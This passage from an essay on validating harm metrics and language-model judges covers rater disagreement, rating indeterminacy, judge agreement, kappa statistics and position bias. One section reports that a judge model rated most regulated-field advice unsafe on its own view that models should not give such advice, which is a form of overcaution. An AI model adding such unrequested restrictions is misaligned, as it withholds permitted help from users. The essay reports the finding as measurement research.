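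All three reasons could apply to the clockmaker story. One rater might miss the sentence about the pills, another might wonder whether a fairy tale can "encourage" anything, and a third might think fiction should be free to show bad decisions turning out well. Better training would help the first rater and clearer instructions the second, but the third rater's objection requires deciding whose values the metric should follow. A majority vote treats all three as the same problem. The reasons also overlap, because a rule exempting fairy tales would clear up the ambiguity but also settle the question of values in the third rater's favour.

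Small panels make it hard to tell mistakes from real differences of opinion. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studied a hate-speech dataset with three raters per post, acknowledges that a two-to-one split could simply mean that one person misread the post. If everyone would agree about a post after a careful reading, but each rater misreads it 10% of the time, three raters would split 27% of the time. If opinion were evenly divided and nobody misread the post, they would split 75% of the time, so a single split fits either explanation. With 100 raters, about 10 would dissent in the first case and about 50 in the second.

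Even a large panel doesn't show whether raters disagree because they read the rule differently or because they have different values. Asking them to explain each label is expensive, and their explanations are often inaccurate. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's rules from the labels. Their program checks every text for 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and finds about ten in a typical text. It gives each concept a separate weight for each rater, and predicts that the rater will label a text "unsafe" if the total weight of its concepts exceeds a threshold. For one rater, a mention of medication might be enough, while another might label the text unsafe only if it also mentions self-harm.

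These models correctly predicted over 80% of the labels in tests that used language models as raters. However, the concepts record what a text mentions, not how it treats the subject. A story that celebrates giving up medication could have the same concepts as one that warns against it, so the method could miss a disagreement about that difference.

### Differences between groups of raters

Random mistakes should not depend on a rater's age or background, so consistent differences between groups suggest another cause. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known dataset for studying these differences. In the more detailed part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy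 violations. A single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe".

The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This probably improved the data, but it could also have removed someone who sincerely thought none of the conversations was unsafe. Of the verdicts from the remaining 104 raters, 33% were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

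A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a group of five experts checked the label. This expert label differed from the raters' majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority label was "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. This suggests that the experts had a stricter standard, since random mistakes would probably have produced a more even split. A judge that copied the experts perfectly would match the raters' majority on only 66% of conversations. Some of the gap comes from majority voting, because a conversation that 45 of the 104 raters consider unsafe can still be labelled "safe".

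*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) used a statistical model to separate the effects of age, gender and ethnicity on safety ratings. Younger raters were more likely to call conversations unsafe. Ethnicity had no clear effect by itself, but it did in combination with gender or with how severe the harm was. For example, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Combined groups like these usually contain few people, so the age difference is probably the more reliable finding.

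Harm ratings can differ between demographic groups even when demographics explain little of the disagreement. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. People who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27.3%.

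The traits could never have explained most of the variation, because much of it comes from some requests being plainly worse than others. Still, two people of the same age, education and politics can have quite different standards. So although a panel that matches the population's demographics is fairer than one that doesn't, researchers also need to know how individuals differ. In the same study, models predicted people's ratings better when they were adapted to individual raters.

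### Why the best match can be the wrong judge

Most rating tasks let people choose only one answer. This is a problem when more than one answer is reasonable under the instructions, which is called rating indeterminacy. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare this forced choice with asking raters to mark every reasonable answer, which they call a response set. If the answers are "harmful" and "harmless", the response set can be only "harmful", only "harmless", or both.

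If raters make no mistakes, the votes in a forced choice depend on two things:

share who choose "harmful" = share who accept only "harmful" + f × share who accept both

Here f is the probability that someone who accepts both answers chooses "harmful". Suppose that, of ten raters who read the clockmaker story, two accept only "harmful", three accept only "harmless" and five accept both. If all five are lenient and choose "harmless", f is 0 and the vote is 8 to 2 for "harmless". If all five are cautious and choose "harmful", f is 1 and the vote is 7 to 3 for "harmful", even though nobody's view of which answers are reasonable has changed.

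Making raters choose one answer therefore hides a second answer they would have accepted, and reducing their votes to a majority label then hides how many of them chose differently. A vote of 8 to 2 could also come from a panel where the eight consider "harmful" an absurd label for the story, and no calculation on the votes alone can distinguish that panel from the first one.

To see how this affects the choice of a judge, suppose the same ten people rate 100 stories:

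| Type of story | Stories | Accept only "harmful" | Accept both | Accept only "harmless" | Forced votes for "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Borderline | 30 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Clearly harmless | 50 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A publisher wants an editor to review any story that at least half the raters could reasonably call harmful. Seven of the ten raters accept "harmful" as a label for the borderline stories, so the editor should see the 30 borderline stories and the 20 clearly harmful ones, 50 in total.

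Judge A accepts only "harmless" for the borderline stories and labels all the others correctly. Judge B accepts both answers for the borderline stories but chooses "harmful" when it has to pick one. It also misses one clearly harmful story and flags two clearly harmless ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority label | 100% | 67% |
| Agreement with the correct decision on review | 70% | 97% |
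| Stories sent to the editor | 20 | 51 |

Standard validation would lead the publisher to choose Judge A, which would send the editor fewer than half of the stories that need review. A researcher who used Judge A to estimate how common such stories are would report 20% instead of 50%. Judge A would be the better choice only if the publisher wanted to catch the stories that most people call harmful when they have to choose.

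Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing response sets directly. For each answer, the calculation squares the difference between the share of raters who accept it and the judge's share, then adds the squares. On a borderline story, 0.7 of the raters accept "harmful" and 0.8 accept "harmless". Judge A's shares are 0 and 1, which gives 0.7² + 0.2² = 0.53. Judge B's are 1 and 1, which gives 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. Averaged over all 100 stories, the error is 0.16 for Judge A and 0.10 for Judge B, including Judge B's three mistakes.

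The researchers tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and the fluency of summaries. The judges that did best on forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse in use than judges chosen by comparing response sets. An early preprint, which tested five judges on toxicity ratings only, reported a figure of 34%.

The human raters in these datasets had each given only one answer, so the researchers had to assume how many would also have accepted another. They expressed this as β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the example, raters choose "harmless" 740 times and would also have accepted "harmful" in 150 of those cases, so β is 0.20. The researchers tried values in the range they had measured for language models, which were asked both to choose one answer and to give every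 answer they would accept. On fluency, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how large the loss from the usual method could be under plausible assumptions, not a loss measured with real raters.

The usual method sometimes worked. On one task about whether one sentence follows from another, Cohen's kappa picked the same judge as a direct test of how well the judges estimated prevalence. Comparing the full spread of forced-choice votes worked almost as well as comparing response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Beyond that, researchers need response sets for some items, but not all. Collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items corrected most of the problem.

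An easier solution is to add a "maybe" option for raters to use whenever both answers are reasonable. Each of the three possible response sets then has its own answer, so a forced choice loses no information. The framework doesn't cover continuous scales, such as 0 to 100. It also assumes that raters who accept the same answers for an item have the same probability of choosing each one, but a cautious rater and a permissive one would probably choose differently.

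### Agreement among judges

Comparing judges needs no human labels, but in the audit of flagged responses the judges often agreed on a wrong answer. Disagreement between judges is also hard to interpret, because their definitions of harm may differ.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge replies by GPT-4o mini. The main set contained 300 replies that gave advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or made decisions about people, such as whether to hire someone. Another 56 replies responded to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it refused the request, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, included warnings and took account of the user's culture.

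The judges agreed fairly well on the safety of the replies about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 in English. For the advice and decisions, alpha was -0.04, although two judges gave the same answer 74% of the time. Most judges rated nearly all these replies safe, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of them unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in a regulated field.

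One judge with a different standard can produce this result. If five judges called every reply safe and a sixth called every reply unsafe, two random judges would agree 67% of the time. The agreement expected by chance would be 72%, so alpha would be about -0.2. The study's agreement figures imply that about 15% of the verdicts were "unsafe", close to the 17% that one judge in six could contribute, so the low alpha doesn't mean the judges were answering at random. They were asked whether a reply was safe, but the instructions didn't specify whether a model should give financial advice at all, and Claude Haiku 4.5 decided that differently from the others. Agreement was much higher where the answer was visible in the text, with an alpha of 0.90 on refusals to requests about violence.

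*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that definitions matter. Its seven judges labelled 563,216 responses to train a cheaper classifier. Two of the judges used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions. One applied the compliance score that Souly and colleagues designed, and the other was a general safety judge. Their kappa was only 0.03, while two judges that used models from different companies had a kappa of 0.67. A difference between models cannot explain the low kappa, but the way the researchers turned the compliance score into a yes-or-no label may explain part of the contrast.

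Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.23 across all seven judges. The researchers then kept only the responses that either no judge or at least five judges had called harmful. This removed about 45% of the data and raised kappa to 0.81.

The filter itself produces such a rise, because it removes the responses on which judges disagree. Suppose seven judges ignore the text and each say "harmful" at random 30% of the time. Their kappa would be 0 before the same filter and about 0.62 after it, with only 11% of the items kept. Filtering can still make sense as a way to get clear training examples, but the higher kappa isn't evidence that the judges are more reliable, and it gives no information about the disputed cases.

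The study's final test has a different problem with its labels. It compared classifiers' verdicts on 42,899 responses with existing labels for the requests that prompted them. A label may be correct for the request but wrong for the response. If a model refuses a harmful request, for example, its reply is safe but the label is still "harmful".

### Self-consistency

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also checked whether each judge gave the same verdict when they translated the replies into five languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, rated one piece of advice unsafe in Hindi because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe although it lacked them too. A judge can also give the same text different scores, as Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) document in *Rating Roulette*.

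These tests need no human labels, but they don't detect a judge that always gives the same answer. GPT-4o mini gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict in all six languages. It was judging its own replies, which may have made it more lenient.

Some changes in wording that look harmless also affect how safe the advice is. The researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite each piece of advice in ten ways, including a more confident version and a more cautious one. A confident "you should take the loan" may well be less safe than "the loan might suit you", so a judge that rates them differently is not necessarily inconsistent. Someone has to check that the two versions deserve the same verdict before counting a changed verdict as a mistake.

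### A written policy

A detailed policy lets researchers ask whether a text breaks a specific rule instead of whether it is harmful. People are more likely to agree on the answer, because they can accept that a story breaks a rule even if they dislike the rule. The policy also makes clear whose decision the metric is supposed to follow, though the values behind it may still be wrong. Researchers can then have trained annotators apply the policy and compare the metric's judgements with theirs.

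This works only if the judge also applies the policy. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including three built specifically for safety. They changed the definition of "unsafe" but kept the requests the same. For instance, a new policy might permit sexual content, or forbid even neutral information about a sensitive subject. They then measured how often a judge's verdict changed and how well its verdicts matched the labels that followed from the new policy.

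The judges mostly applied the standards they had learned in training, even when the prompt specified different ones. Alloula and colleagues compare this to a strong prior belief that new evidence hardly changes. They also mention a smaller study in which some of the four judges adjusted when a strict definition became more lenient, so the problem may depend on the judge and on how unusual the new rule is.

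When a policy changes, the most useful figure is the judge's accuracy on the requests whose correct label has changed. Ordinary accuracy can hide a judge's failure to apply the new policy, as it hid the failure of the judge that labelled every text "safe". Suppose 10 requests in 100 mention alcohol, and a new policy makes them unsafe. A judge that ignores the change but is otherwise perfect still gets 90% right. Counting changed verdicts is not enough, since a judge could change its verdict on 10 unrelated requests.

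The judges were better at using new facts than new rules. The researchers wrote 194 English requests with slang or events from after July 2024, too recent for many of the judges' training data. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the average F1 score by 0.06, and irrelevant explanations did little damage. On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of local terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms. Someone who gives a judge an unusual policy on alcohol can therefore expect it to understand a new word for alcohol, but should test whether it follows the policy.

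### Pairs with a known order

People who disagree about where harm begins may still agree about which of two texts is worse. Suppose two versions of a story have severities of 4 and 6 on a 10-point scale. A strict reader who objects to anything above 3 would flag both, and a lenient reader who objects only above 7 would flag neither. Both readers would say the second version is worse.

Researchers can check a harm metric by writing pairs of texts in which one version has an extra harmful element, then counting how often the metric gives that version the higher harm score. The versions should differ only in what the metric is supposed to measure. The two versions of the crime story about Marlow would make a poor pair, because the one that names the poison also leaves out the inspector's insult. The added details also make the story longer, so the milder version needs harmless details of similar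 length. Otherwise a metric could pass the test by giving longer texts higher scores.

The *PluriHarms* requests show that the intended order of harm should be checked against people's ratings. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. For the 150 requests the researchers selected, the intended level of harm was clearly related to people's average ratings, but the correlation of 0.59 was far from perfect.

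The correlation probably understates how well the method would work for comparing two versions of the same request. The selection included at most two versions of any original request, so the correlation mostly reflects comparisons between requests about different subjects. A fairly mild question about hurting a child may seem worse than a blatant request for help with tax fraud. Also, 64% of the selected requests came from the middle three levels, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. In a better test, people would compare two versions of the same request, and the results would include only the pairs on which nearly everyone agreed.

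A judge that orders every pair correctly may still have a badly chosen cutoff, so that it flags both versions of every story, or neither. Pairs can show that a score moves in the right direction, but someone still has to decide the score at which a story should be flagged.

### The full distribution of ratings

Another option is to have the judge predict the share of people who object, as toxicity classifiers do, so that it doesn't have to declare either side right. One common measure of the error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

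KL = h × ln(h / j) + (1 − h) × ln((1 − h) / (1 − j))

Here h is the share of people who call the text harmful and j is the judge's prediction of that share. The divergence is 0 when the two are equal. When h is 0.4, a prediction of 0.01 gives a divergence of 1.18 and a prediction of 0.7 gives 0.19. Only the first prediction matches the majority label, "harmless", but it is much further from the actual ratings by this measure because it predicts that 1% of people will call the text harmful when 40% do.

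This method needs a large panel. The standard error of a 33% share is about 5 percentage points with 104 raters, as in DICES, but 21 points with five.

An average can also hide differences between groups. If 20% of older readers and 80% of younger readers object to a story, and the panel has equal numbers of both, the overall share is 50%, the same as if each group were evenly divided. A judge that predicts 50% would be right about the panel in both cases, but in the first it would be wrong by 30 points about each group. Reporting the distribution for each group shows the difference. A publisher would still have to decide whose objections should count, and the votes would still depend on how people choose when they consider both answers reasonable.

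### What people do afterwards

All these methods compare a score with an opinion, a rule or another score. To test whether text changes what people do, researchers can randomly assign people to work on a task with or without a model's help and then compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or more determined. For dangerous subjects, the task has to be a harmless substitute that requires similar skills, so the results may not apply to the dangerous task.

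A trial could test a story in a similar way. Half the readers would get the clockmaker story, and the other half a version in which the daughter becomes ill after she stops taking her pills. Everyone would then answer questions about how safe it is to stop a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor. If the two groups' answers differed, the ending must have influenced what readers said. The trial would not show how many people would stop taking their medicine.

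Trials need to be large to give a clear answer. Suppose 20% of people complete a task without a model's help and 30% with it. Researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 in each group, they would miss it about four times in five, so a small trial that finds no significant effect is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Validating a harm metric is harder than testing whether one model helps with one task, because researchers must check whether higher scores go with larger effects across many texts. They could give separate groups of people responses that the metric had scored low, medium or high, and check whether success at a task rises with the score. Even then, a score that predicts success at one task may not predict success at another.

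## How often are metrics checked against people, and what do the usual figures hide?

Comparing a metric with human ratings is much easier than running a trial, but most papers that use a model as a judge do not report doing it. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (natural language generation), Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) screened 14,171 papers from four language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 3,334 on open-ended tasks such as dialogue, translation and summarisation.

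Fewer than 1% of these papers used a model judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, so model judges are now more common than human raters in this research. About 95% of the papers used at least one other automatic metric, often an old one such as BLEU or ROUGE.

### Counting the checks

Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 254 compared it with human evaluation. The result sounds quite different depending on which papers one divides by:

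| Papers in the denominator | Number | Share that checked a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Used both a judge and human evaluation | 433 | 58.7% |
| Used a judge | 679 | 37.4% |
| All papers, 2020 to 2025 | 3,334 | 7.6% |
| All papers from 2025 | Not given | 16% |

The 7.6% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because most of the 3,334 papers had no judge to check. The 16% figure for 2025 is misleading for the same reason. In that year 46% of papers used a judge, so about 35% of the papers that used one checked it (16/46), which is close to the figure for the whole period.

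Of the 425 papers that did not check their judge, 246 had no human evaluation. The other 179 had human ratings but did not compare them with the judge's. In about three quarters of these, people and the judge had rated at least one of the same qualities, so the researchers could have made the comparison with little extra work.

Judges do not seem to be replacing people within individual papers. About 64% of the papers with a judge also had human evaluation, compared with 48% of the others. Papers with a judge were still 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation after adjusting for year, task and conference. Perhaps researchers who evaluate their work thoroughly tend to use both.

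### A survey by language models

The survey used three language models to answer four yes-or-no questions about each of its 14,171 papers, such as whether the paper used a model judge. A fourth model checked the combined answers. Nobody read all the papers, so the survey itself needed validation.

The models and human readers agreed on whether a paper used a judge for 95% of 110 papers. All the errors were false positives, and about 16% of the papers that the models identified as using a judge did not use one. If that rate held for the 679 papers, only about 570 used a judge, and the share of those that checked it could be as high as 45%.

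It was harder to decide whether a paper had checked its judge. Two researchers reading the same paper agreed only 76% of the time in a sample of 90, with a kappa of 0.45. The models matched the researchers' combined answers 89% of the time. The 37% is a rough figure, partly because people disagree about what counts as a check.

The models did much worse at extracting the results. Human readers found an average of 13.9 comparisons between a judge and people in each paper, while the models found 4.3. The software that converted the papers to plain text had lost most of the tables, where researchers usually report results for individual qualities. Overall quality made up 26% of the results that the models found but 6% of those that people found. Yang and colleagues therefore relied on 70 papers read by people to compare agreement on different qualities.

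In those papers, the correlations between the judges' scores and human ratings were moderately high for overall quality. For coherence and fluency, the median correlation was near or below 0.4, and results varied widely. An automatic survey that dropped the tables would have missed much of the less favourable evidence.

A correlation of 0.4 is not always a bad result. The HANNA coherence ratings had a ceiling of about 0.54, so a judge that reached 0.4 would have achieved about three quarters of the maximum. A low correlation can also occur because all the texts were about equally fluent. But whatever the cause, a researcher still can't learn much from such a judge about whether a particular story is coherent.

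The survey has little direct evidence about fiction because 78% of the papers concern dialogue, translation, summarisation or question answering. Its results on harm are also limited, although 47 papers on dialogue used a judge with explicit safety criteria. Human evaluation of dialogue rarely covers safety, so many of these judges probably could not be checked against human ratings.

### Metrics with no stated purpose

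Before checking a metric, researchers have to decide which human rating it should match, but many don't. Yang and colleagues searched 50 randomly chosen papers for a statement of what each metric was supposed to measure. Two annotators agreed that there was one for only 21% of the 183 metrics. Only 6% of the papers had an explanation for every metric used.

When papers did give a purpose for a metric, they often gave different ones for the same metric. They used BLEU to measure coherence, relevance or how much of the content was preserved, and perplexity to measure fluency, coherence or style. A high correlation between perplexity and fluency ratings would support using it to measure fluency, but wouldn't test the other two uses.

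The researchers sorted evaluation criteria using an existing list of 111 qualities. They added creativity and harmful content because the list had no suitable entries for either.

### Checked in English, used elsewhere

A paper can also check its judge on the wrong texts. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used judges in multilingual settings or in languages with little available data. Of these, 23 (70%) compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language.

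This is nearly twice the rate Yang and colleagues found, but the two surveys chose papers differently. The multilingual survey searched titles and abstracts for words such as "judge" and "evaluator", so it probably found more papers in which the judge was a main subject. It also counted a paper as having checked its judge even if the check covered only one of several languages.

One of the 23 papers built a judge of coherence for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, the language in which models are usually strongest. Another paper used judges to score answers in Yorùbá, a West African language, with no human check. Evidence suggests that skipping human checks in languages other than English is risky. In one study the survey cites, agreement between judges and people fell for Bengali and Odia. In another, GPT-4 tended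 to give scores that were too high, especially in languages with less data.

### A gap that chance does not explain

Researchers who do check a judge against people can still mislead readers by reporting only raw agreement, which includes matches due to chance. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models and found that raw agreement with people was much higher than kappa, which corrects for chance. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, the gap averaged 38.6 percentage points.

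The best judge there by kappa was Gemini 3.1 Pro. It agreed with people 84.9% of the time, and its kappa was 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance and put chance agreement at about one third. But that would give a much higher kappa:

(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

With chance agreement of one half, kappa would be 0.70. To bring it down to 0.511, chance agreement would have to be 69%.

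Ties probably explain most of the difference. The 84.9% leaves out every comparison in which people judged the two answers equally good. The paper does not state whether kappa leaves these ties out too. Kappa probably includes them, because the paper describes MT-Bench as having three balanced labels, which give the chance agreement of one third.

An invented set of 300 comparisons shows how both figures could be right:

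| People's verdict | Comparisons | Judge gives the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is better | 100 | 85 |
| Second answer is better | 100 | 85 |
| Tie | 100 | 32 |

Without the ties, the judge agrees with people on 170 of 200 comparisons, or 85%. With the ties included, it agrees on 202 of 300, or 67.3%. Chance agreement is one third, so kappa is (0.673 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.51. The judge usually picks the answer people prefer when they see a difference, but it agrees with them on only 32 of the 100 ties.

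RewardBench supports this explanation. It has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, with no human ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels on 95.6% of the pairs, which would give a kappa of 0.91 if chance agreement were one half. The published kappa is 0.898, so correcting for chance explains about three quarters of the gap between percent agreement and kappa, which is much smaller here.

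Which figure matters depends on what the judge is used for. An editor choosing between two drafts of the clockmaker story loses little if the judge picks a winner when both are equally good. But a researcher testing whether a new model writes better stories than an old one could mistake those arbitrary choices for a real difference.

### Five names for one number

Some papers report several statistics that look similar, which can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch show that five of them are always equal on yes-or-no labels: the Pearson, Spearman and tie-adjusted Kendall correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient.

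The classifier from the first section illustrates this. It correctly flagged 8 harmful texts, missed 2, wrongly flagged 12 harmless ones and passed 78. If a, b, c and d stand for these four counts, then

phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = 600 / 1,200 = 0.5

Kendall's tau compares pairs of texts instead. The human raters order 10 × 90 = 900 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless text. The classifier flagged 20 texts and passed 80, so it orders 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. The raters and the classifier order 8 × 78 = 624 pairs the same way and 2 × 12 = 24 the opposite way, so tau is (624 − 24) / √(900 × 1,600), or 0.5 again. Spearman's rho replaces the labels with ranks, but with only two labels this just renames them and leaves the correlation unchanged.

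Kappa has the same numerator, apart from a factor of 2, but a different denominator:

κ = 2(ad − bc) / ((a + b)(b + d) + (c + d)(a + c)) = 1,200 / 2,600 = 0.46

Kappa is lower than phi because the classifier flagged 20 texts and people flagged only 10. If both had flagged the same number, the two statistics would be equal. A gap between them shows that the classifier is either stricter or more lenient than people, but not which. A second classifier that caught 8 harmful texts, missed 12 and raised 2 false alarms would have exactly the same phi and kappa. Its precision would be 80% instead of 40%, and its recall 40% instead of 80%, so the two classifiers can be told apart only by the counts or by precision and recall.

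The five statistics measure different things on a five-point creativity scale. The Pearson correlation depends on the distances between scores, while the other two correlations depend on their order, so reporting more than one can be useful.

### When a judge declines to answer

Rao and Callison-Burch also reviewed 24 papers on model judges and found that they handle ties, refusals and unusable replies in different ways, usually without explaining why. The choice can change the result. In their example, people and a judge each answer "yes", "no" or "cannot assess" for 100 items:

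| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items counted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the item | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count it as "no" | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third answer | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

The first row covers only the items that both sides were willing to judge, and these may be the easy ones. The second row can be dangerous if the question is whether a text is harmful, because it counts a story that the judge could not assess as safe. The third row treats "cannot assess" as an answer that can be right or wrong. Researchers should therefore report how often the judge declined to answer and how they treated those cases.

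They also need to avoid counting related scores as independent evidence. Suppose a judge rates 100 stories on 11 qualities, and the errors in its scores for the same story have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,100 scores then carry about as much information as

1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) = 183

independent ones. A margin of error based on 1,100 scores would be far too narrow. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend estimating it by repeatedly drawing whole items, in this case stories, so that all the scores for a story stay together.

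### Rankings that change between benchmarks

A judge that does well on one benchmark may do poorly on another. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by kappa. Llama 3.3 70B, which Tutone and colleagues used to score stories, came 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer in each of 350 pairs is objectively correct. MiniMax M2.7 came 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks.

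Some of this movement is noise. The judges' kappas on MT-Bench lie between 0.376 and 0.511, and judges next to each other in the ranking differ by 0.007 on average. The standard error of each kappa is roughly 0.015, rising to about 0.05 for the weaker judges on JudgeBench. The paper gives no margins of error, on the grounds that it tested every item in each benchmark. The margins still matter, because anyone who uses a benchmark to choose a judge will apply that judge to other texts.

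Noise cannot explain everything, though. Llama's kappa was 0.283 on JudgeBench and Claude Opus 4.6's was 0.875, although the two had differed by only 0.024 on MT-Bench. Recognising a correct solution to a mathematics problem requires different skills from predicting which chatbot answer people will like. Neither benchmark shows whether a judge can rate fiction, so a high leaderboard position is weak evidence that a judge will rate stories well.

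### Position and length

Norman and colleagues measured sensitivity to the order of answers in two ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which a judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places. Position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%. A judge can have a high flip rate and little position bias if it favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18.1% of pairs but had a position bias of 2 percentage points.

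The published position bias may be too high for some judges. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first in 20 of 100 pairs, and picks the same answer in both orders in the other 80. Over both orders, the first answer wins 120 of 200 verdicts, or 60%. The flip rate is 20%, and the position bias is 10 points, the distance from an even split. Without ties, position bias cannot exceed half the flip rate. Yet Qwen 3 8B had a flip rate of 18.9% and a reported bias of 19.2 points, about twice the maximum of roughly 9.5. The researchers may have counted ties as losses for the first answer, or reported the difference between the two answers' shares.

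The order of the answers still affected the verdicts. On JudgeBench, Qwen's test-retest reliability was 0.979, but its verdict changed on 36.7% of pairs when the answers were swapped. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.915, and its verdict changed on 21.9% of pairs. Repeating the test in a single order would not have revealed this problem. Anyone who uses a judge to compare stories should run each pair in both orders and could treat a changed verdict as a tie.

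For all 21 judges in this study, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This suggests little bias towards long answers, but the correlation also depends on the quality of what the extra words add. If longer answers are often more complete, a fair judge should favour them slightly, and a correlation of zero could even reflect a bias towards short ones. Adding words without adding content, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did, is a more direct test.

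Norman and colleagues caution that their result covers only one set of instructions for comparing answers. The result does not contradict the evidence that judges of creativity gave higher scores to longer stories.

### Orderly rankings from noisy verdicts

A benchmark can also produce a stable ranking without measuring the qualities it names. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, which tests chatbots on 500 difficult questions. They asked four judges to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. They tested how well the five scores predicted that verdict:

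overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + remainder

The b's are weights chosen to give the best fit. If a judge bases its verdict on the five criteria, the remainder should be small. The remainder accounted for 26% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B in one of its settings. Allowing for curved relationships and combinations of criteria reduced the remainder only slightly.

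When the remainder is large, a researcher can't explain the judge's overall verdict using the five criteria. The judge may still agree with people, since its verdict may reflect something important that the criteria left out, or its five scores may be noisy.

The criteria were also hard to tell apart, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. Tutone and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked their judge for eleven scores at once. When Feuer and colleagues asked for each score separately, the scores changed considerably but the chatbots' ranking stayed much the same.

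Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, a chess system that gives each model a single number based on its wins and losses. After the conversion, the criteria explained almost all the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides uncertainty. Part of the improvement in explained variation may be legitimate, because combining hundreds of verdicts reduces random error, as it did for the systems in HANNA. But combining verdicts cannot make the criteria distinct, so the ranking might reflect a general impression rather than a specific criterion such as safety.

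A single rating can also hide circular preferences. A judge might prefer story A to B for its humour, B to C for its plot and C to A for its prose. Each story wins once and loses once, so all three get the same rating. A reader who saw only the ratings would conclude that the judge had no preference, when it had a clear one in every pair.

### Did judges come into use too early?

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted model judges before showing that they were valid. Papers usually justify a judge by claiming that it can stand in for people, evaluates well, can handle large amounts of text, or is cheap. The first claim is the most important here because the others matter little if the judge measures the wrong thing.

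Early studies supported using LLMs as judges by showing that their scores correlated with existing human ratings. This correlation is only as informative as the ratings themselves. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation, which found that researchers often left criteria undefined and gave raters vague instructions. If raters understood fluency differently, a judge that matches their average score reflects a mixture of their definitions.

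The best reply to their argument is that human evaluation is inconsistent and often poorly reported, so it is unfair to compare automatic judges with an ideal panel that few researchers assemble. An automatic judge may well be better than a crowd worker who hasn't read the story.

But replacing human raters with a language model doesn't make a vague criterion clearer. When people disagree about what "coherent" means, their scores vary, and researchers can see from the low agreement that something is wrong. A single model applies one interpretation to every text, so its scores can be as consistent as Beluga's were on the HANNA stories, and researchers get no sign that the criterion is unclear.

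Model judges can also spread the same error across more studies, because many papers use the same few models, while different panels of people make partly different mistakes. In the multilingual survey, 26 of the 33 papers used a GPT model as a judge. If such a model gives a certain kind of prose higher scores than it deserves, papers that use it may agree only because they share its bias. Using related models to train and evaluate a system makes this worse, because the system can learn to produce the kind of prose the judge overrates.

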